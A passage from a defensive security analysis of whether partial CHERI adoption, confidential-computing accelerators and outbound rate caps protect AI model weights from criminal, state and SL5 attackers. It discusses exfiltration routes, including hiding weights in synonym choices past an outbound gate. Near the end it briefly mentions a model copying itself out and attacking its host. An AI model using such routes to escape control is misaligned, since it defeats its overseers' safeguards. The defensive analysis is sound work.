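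Premise 3 matches CHERI's original strategy. Watson and colleagues focused on applications because these contain so much code and are so often where attackers enter a system. On a machine learning server, the front end is exposed and fairly easy to convert.

The runtime is still exposed, because requests also shape the arrays it handles. A converted front end can reduce this exposure but not remove it. If the runtime has a bug that appears only with prompts of more than 131,072 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), the front end can reject those prompts. It can also decode an uploaded image itself and pass on a pixel array of fixed size. But it cannot reliably filter out requests that trigger a bug through an unusual combination of ordinary values.

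Partial adoption gives the weights some protection because it removes attack routes that depend on a memory error in a converted component, including some that attackers use in practice. This does not make the weights safe, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining routes. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

### The case against

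The sceptic's argument is shorter:

1. Some legacy component must read the weights to do its work.
2. An SL5 attacker can reach that component through another bug, a supplier or an insider.
3. The weights therefore stay exposed.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong, because the runtime may only have to tell the accelerator where the weights are. The sceptic can instead say that some legacy component must either read the weights or control a device that does, since a component that controls the device can command it to copy the weights back. This revised premise holds for the partly converted server described earlier, but would fail if the accelerator rejected such commands.

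Premise 2 combines three quite different routes. The software around the accelerator is a promising place to look for a second bug. RAND noted in 2024 that researchers were still reporting severe GPU driver flaws at a high rate, and that no public programme paid people to find them. It also considered CUDA, TensorFlow and PyTorch unlikely to be secure, because they have too many dependencies or allow too much flexibility.

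The attacker still has to deliver an input that triggers the bug. Anyone can send a prompt to a commercial service, but the facility that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no connection to outside networks. It is mainly for research inside an AI company, so no outside customer sends it requests. Systems that handle the weights sit in an additional isolated area called a weight enclave, which runs only software that the organisation has tested and signed.

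Isolation makes the attack harder but not impossible. RAND cites a study of 17 malware families that used USB devices to cross into isolated networks over 15 years, and researchers suspected that states were behind all of them. An attacker with years to work can also wait for an unintended connection. An expert told RAND that automated tests on secret government networks found about 300 of these a year.

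An attacker who can plant a few lines of code in a supplier's runtime needs no accidental bug, because those lines would have the runtime's own access to the weights. CHERI's early work on compartments did not address this attacker. Watson and colleagues assumed in 2015 that programmers were well-meaning victims of an unsafe language, although they thought modest changes would let their design tolerate a malicious supplier. The more recent tests with a hostile library suggest that the software cannot yet do this. Signing code offers limited help, because a signature proves only who released a program.

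An insider may not need to attack the runtime either. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk. The two-person approval mentioned earlier must include someone from the most closely vetted group, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against this attacker without government help.

Premise 2 is therefore credible for the attacker it describes, whose budget Thiergart and colleagues put at up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can try all three routes at once and combine them, for example by having an insider bring in the input that triggers a bug. The premise is much less credible for an attacker with a few months and one purchased exploit.

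### From reading the weights to taking them

An attacker who can read a terabyte of weights still has to get them out of the building, which the sceptic also overlooks. The hardware cap on outgoing data described earlier could prevent that transfer even if nobody notices the theft.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Suppose a service sends customers 100,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each. The cap must allow at least 400 kilobytes per second, and a thief who used the whole allowance could remove the 10¹² bytes in the earlier example in 29 days. An enclave for a small research team might need only 1,000 tokens per second, and at that rate the same theft would take almost eight years.

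An operator can lower the cap by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies or combining results inside the enclave. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both views may be right, for different services.

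The cap also does little to protect small secrets. Even at the research team's rate of 4 kilobytes per second, an attacker could send out the 32-byte decryption key in eight milliseconds. The key is useful to a thief who already has the encrypted file. A thief could realistically get that file in this design, because transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical drives, which someone could steal or copy.

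The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow where a strict outbound limit covers every connection, because an attacker who can read the weights still cannot send out enough of them in time. It mostly does follow on a server that sends large amounts of data to customers.

### Small components to convert first

An operator could also move a few small components to separate machines and convert those machines completely. A key service, for example, needs no accelerator, Python interpreter or vendor runtime, so no closed library would prevent its conversion. It could run on CheriBSD with a pure-capability kernel while the accelerator server kept running ordinary Linux. These machines would handle little data, so a modest CHERI processor might be fast enough.

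Four components look most worthwhile. The choice and the conditions are original analysis.

| Component | What conversion helps to prevent | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | A malformed request that reads the key from memory | The service releases the key only to a recipient whose identity it has verified, and erases every copy it no longer needs |
| Decryptor | A malformed weight file that gives an attacker control of the process with the key | The decryptor verifies the file before parsing it, and sends plaintext only to the accelerator |
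| Request parser | A hostile request that takes over the front end | The parser can reach neither the weights nor the accelerator, and passes on only arrays of checked size |
| Outbound gate | A malformed reply from a compromised server that takes over the gate | All outgoing data passes through the gate, and separate hardware limits the rate |

The key service probably offers the most protection for the least work, because it is small and its key unlocks every stored copy of the model. Erasing old copies of the key from memory matters because freed memory can remain readable until revocation, and a leak of 32 bytes is enough to expose the key. The service must also refuse to give the key to the legacy runtime, or an attacker could take over the runtime and request it.

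The decryptor's condition is the hardest to meet. Converting the decryptor protects the key and the decryption process, but not the weights once they reach a staging buffer that the legacy runtime can read. An accelerator that decrypts the weights itself would help the operator more.

Converting the request parser is worthwhile for any server open to customers. It matters less at first for an isolated research enclave, though attackers who have entered the company's wider network could still send requests to it.

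The operator must assume that an attacker may control the machine sending data to the outbound gate. The gate's parser may therefore receive hostile input, and a memory error in the parser could let the attacker switch off the gate's checks. Converting the gate's software to CHERI makes this less likely, but it does not help the gate recognise weights hidden in ordinary-looking replies, for example in the choice between two synonyms. The rate cap has to limit that leak, so it belongs in separate hardware that the gate's software cannot change.

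RAND supports this general direction. At SL4, it recommends specialised hardware for all external interfaces and no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or software assurances at the most critical points. A converted gate on an ordinary CHERI processor would still not meet that standard, because its policy would be implemented in software.

### Taking the host out of the trusted computing base

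All of these measures try to make the host computer safer. Thiergart and colleagues take a different approach in version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026. They want the accelerator to protect the model even if an attacker fully controls the host. Loading a model would then work roughly like this:

1. The accelerator starts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and records exactly what it started.
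2. It signs this record with a key built into the chip. A remote service checks the signature before it releases any data, a process called attestation.
3. The service sends the weights in encrypted form, and the host passes them on without being able to read them.
4. The accelerator blocks the host's access to a region of its memory, then decrypts the weights there.
5. It encrypts any data that leaves the region before it lets the host read the result.

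In the earlier 1 GiB staging buffer example, an attacker who controlled the runtime would collect every fill but get only encrypted data. If the attacker ordered the weights copied back, the copy would also be encrypted, or the operation would fail. The runtime could remain legacy code with an unrestricted DDC, because neither it nor the host's kernel would be in the trusted computing base for the weights' secrecy.

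Composition attacks would still be possible, and Thiergart and colleagues offer two ways to prevent them. The first is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order. The second is for the operator to join many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it reveals nothing by itself or in combination with others. The second approach doesn't require the chip vendor's help, but fused kernels may be harder to build and maintain.

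Current products do not provide all of this. Thiergart and colleagues write that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the host. They cite an NVIDIA paper from August 2025, so newer chips or firmware may differ. They add that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, more promising. It leaves the main processor out of the trusted computing base and lets the accelerator control its own memory isolation and check the sequence of tasks.

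A research design takes years to become a product. Buyers have to ask for such features before the vendor finishes designing the chip, because nobody can add them afterward. The task force behind the standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

Other security specialists favour this direction. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed on two subjects, one of which was confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of AI security by importance, placing confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof secure weight module eighth. Neither was among the six areas they ranked highest for cost-effectiveness, probably because new hardware is expensive.

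A secure weight module would resemble a hardware security module, a device that many banks use to perform calculations with cryptographic keys without revealing them. RAND recommended developing a similar device for machine learning, which would presumably hold the weights and return only the model's outputs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND report and the 2026 agenda, and the SL5 standard acknowledges contributions from several people involved in the other two documents. The agenda also discloses that some of its authors' companies could profit from its recommendations, but the disclosure does not list confidential computing or the weight module among them.

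Excluding the host with a redesigned accelerator protects the secrecy of the weights better than partly converting the host to CHERI. Both approaches need new hardware and the accelerator vendor's cooperation, but only the redesigned accelerator removes the legacy runtime's access to the weights.

### What CHERI would still protect

CHERI would still be useful in several places if such accelerators became available. One is the service that checks an accelerator's signature and releases the weights. It would become a very attractive target, because an attacker who took it over could have the weights encrypted for their own machine. The service is small and handles complicated data from outside, so it is a good candidate for conversion.

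The accelerator's firmware is another candidate. Thiergart and colleagues note that firmware implements all the accelerator's other security mechanisms, and they require the manufacturer to sign it, but signed firmware can still contain a buffer overflow. If a vendor ran these mechanisms on a small CHERI core, the core would trap many such overflows. Nobody appears to have announced an accelerator that does this.

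Some accelerators, such as Blackwell, depend on a trusted execution environment. Compiling the code inside that environment for CHERI would make memory errors in that code less dangerous, but the operator would need a server processor that supports both CHERI and trusted execution.

CHERI could protect more than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also list research code and the models' inputs and outputs as assets that need protection, and they want the service to stay available and correct. An attacker who controls the host can delete data or stop the machine even if the accelerator keeps every weight secret.

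### What the security plans say about CHERI

The SL5 standard never mentions CHERI or hardware memory safety, and RAND's summary tables for its five security levels do not name CHERI either. The closest entry in those tables, at the lowest level, lists processor features that make memory errors harder to exploit. RAND says that all modern processors have these features, so the entry requires much less than CHERI provides. Of the ten areas that Gekker and colleagues rank highest for importance, one concerns AI systems that write more secure code, but none of the descriptions mentions CHERI or memory-safe processors.

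These omissions may reflect the documents' scope, so they don't show that the specialists considered CHERI and rejected it. RAND deliberately left out measures that needed new research or might not be feasible, which could explain why it didn't include CHERI in 2024. The SL5 standard is a partial draft that covers only measures with long lead times and adds them to existing government baselines.

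But a CHERI server processor would have a very long lead time, so if the task force thought SL5 depended on one, the draft would have been a natural place to ask for it. The most likely reason the task force didn't ask is that its members expect to protect the weights by excluding the host, and so have less reason to care how the host's software handles pointers.

### When AI systems search for the bugs

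Gekker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI's growing capabilities help attackers find vulnerabilities and attack on a larger scale. Nobody appears to have compared how well AI systems attack legacy and converted versions of the same program, so the effect on partial conversion has to be inferred.

In a simple model, a component has *n* usable flaws, and an attacker independently has a probability *p* of finding each one before the operator fixes it. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a parser has ten usable flaws and conversion blocks six of them, that chance falls from 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ to 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

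| Chance of finding each flaw | Legacy parser, ten flaws | Converted parser, four flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 8% |
| 30% | 97% | 76% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 99% |

As attackers get better at finding flaws, conversion at first becomes more valuable. If the attacker has a 2% chance of finding each flaw, conversion lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, and at 30% it lowers the risk by about 21. But the remaining risk rises from 8% to 76%, and if the attacker finds most flaws, conversion hardly matters. Conversion keeps its value best in a component small enough that no usable flaw remains afterward. A key service could come close to this, but an accelerator runtime with millions of lines of code could not.

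The risk from the legacy runtime rises throughout. If the runtime also has ten flaws that requests can reach, the attacker's chance of finding one rises from 18% to 97%, whether or not the parser is converted.

Defenders can use the same tools, and each flaw they fix reduces *n* for everyone. They have an advantage in code they wrote themselves, since they can search it before release. With a closed runtime, the operator has to wait for the vendor's fix before installing it. RAND allows up to 21 days for security updates on production systems at its second level. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what the vendor fixed, and AI systems could make that considerably faster. During those days, CHERI often protects a converted component but not a legacy one.

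AI may also reduce the work of conversion by finding code that uses pointers and integers interchangeably. That would help with open-source frameworks, where the work is large but mostly routine. For a closed runtime, it would help only the vendor.

The attacker may also be the model on the server. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and Gekker and colleagues list AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure as a priority for study. Such a model is already past the request parser, and its outputs go directly to the framework and runtime. Converting the parser would therefore not help against it, but a converted outbound gate and a strict rate cap still could help.

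Faster discovery of vulnerabilities makes it more worthwhile to convert small, critical components and riskier to leave a large legacy runtime unconverted. As long as requests can reach that runtime, its exposure probably matters more for the weights than the protection gained by converting the smaller components.

### Verdicts for three kinds of attacker

Attackers differ mainly in how many routes they can try. Let *s*, *u* and *i* be the chances of reaching the weights through software, a supplier and an insider. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *i*). Partial conversion lowers only *s*. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

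| Attacker | Software, before and after | Supplier | Insider | Any route, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 30%, 10% | 2% | 5% | 35%, 16% |
| Ordinary state operation | 60%, 30% | 20% | 15% | 73%, 52% |
| SL5 attacker | 90%, 50% | 60% | 50% | 98%, 90% |

Partial adoption gives worthwhile protection against **criminal groups**. These groups often rely on known flaws, stolen passwords and exploits they can buy, and few can plant code in an accelerator vendor's runtime. If their attack depends on a memory error in the front end, converting the front end may stop it. Basic security measures should still come first. RAND describes how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung through phishing, hijacked phone numbers and similar methods. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same category as criminal groups, but partial adoption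 does almost nothing to stop those employees.

Partial adoption gives useful but insufficient protection against **ordinary state operations**. RAND means operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, so each target receives a limited share of the state's people and exploits. Conversion could make one target hard enough to attack that the state tries another or waits. But a state with 50 zero-days can use several on one server, and a hybrid kernel or legacy runtime gives it places to use them. RAND recommends four independent layers of security against these operations. A partly converted server would supply at most one, and the operator would still need a strict limit on outbound data.

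**Against SL5 attackers**, partial adoption does not protect the weights. These attackers can keep looking until they find a flaw in the legacy runtime, and they can target its vendor and the operator's staff at the same time. Conversion still has limited use in the key service, the outbound gate and the service that verifies accelerators, each running on its own machine. The accelerator itself has to keep the weights from the host, and the rate cap has to hold if that protection fails.
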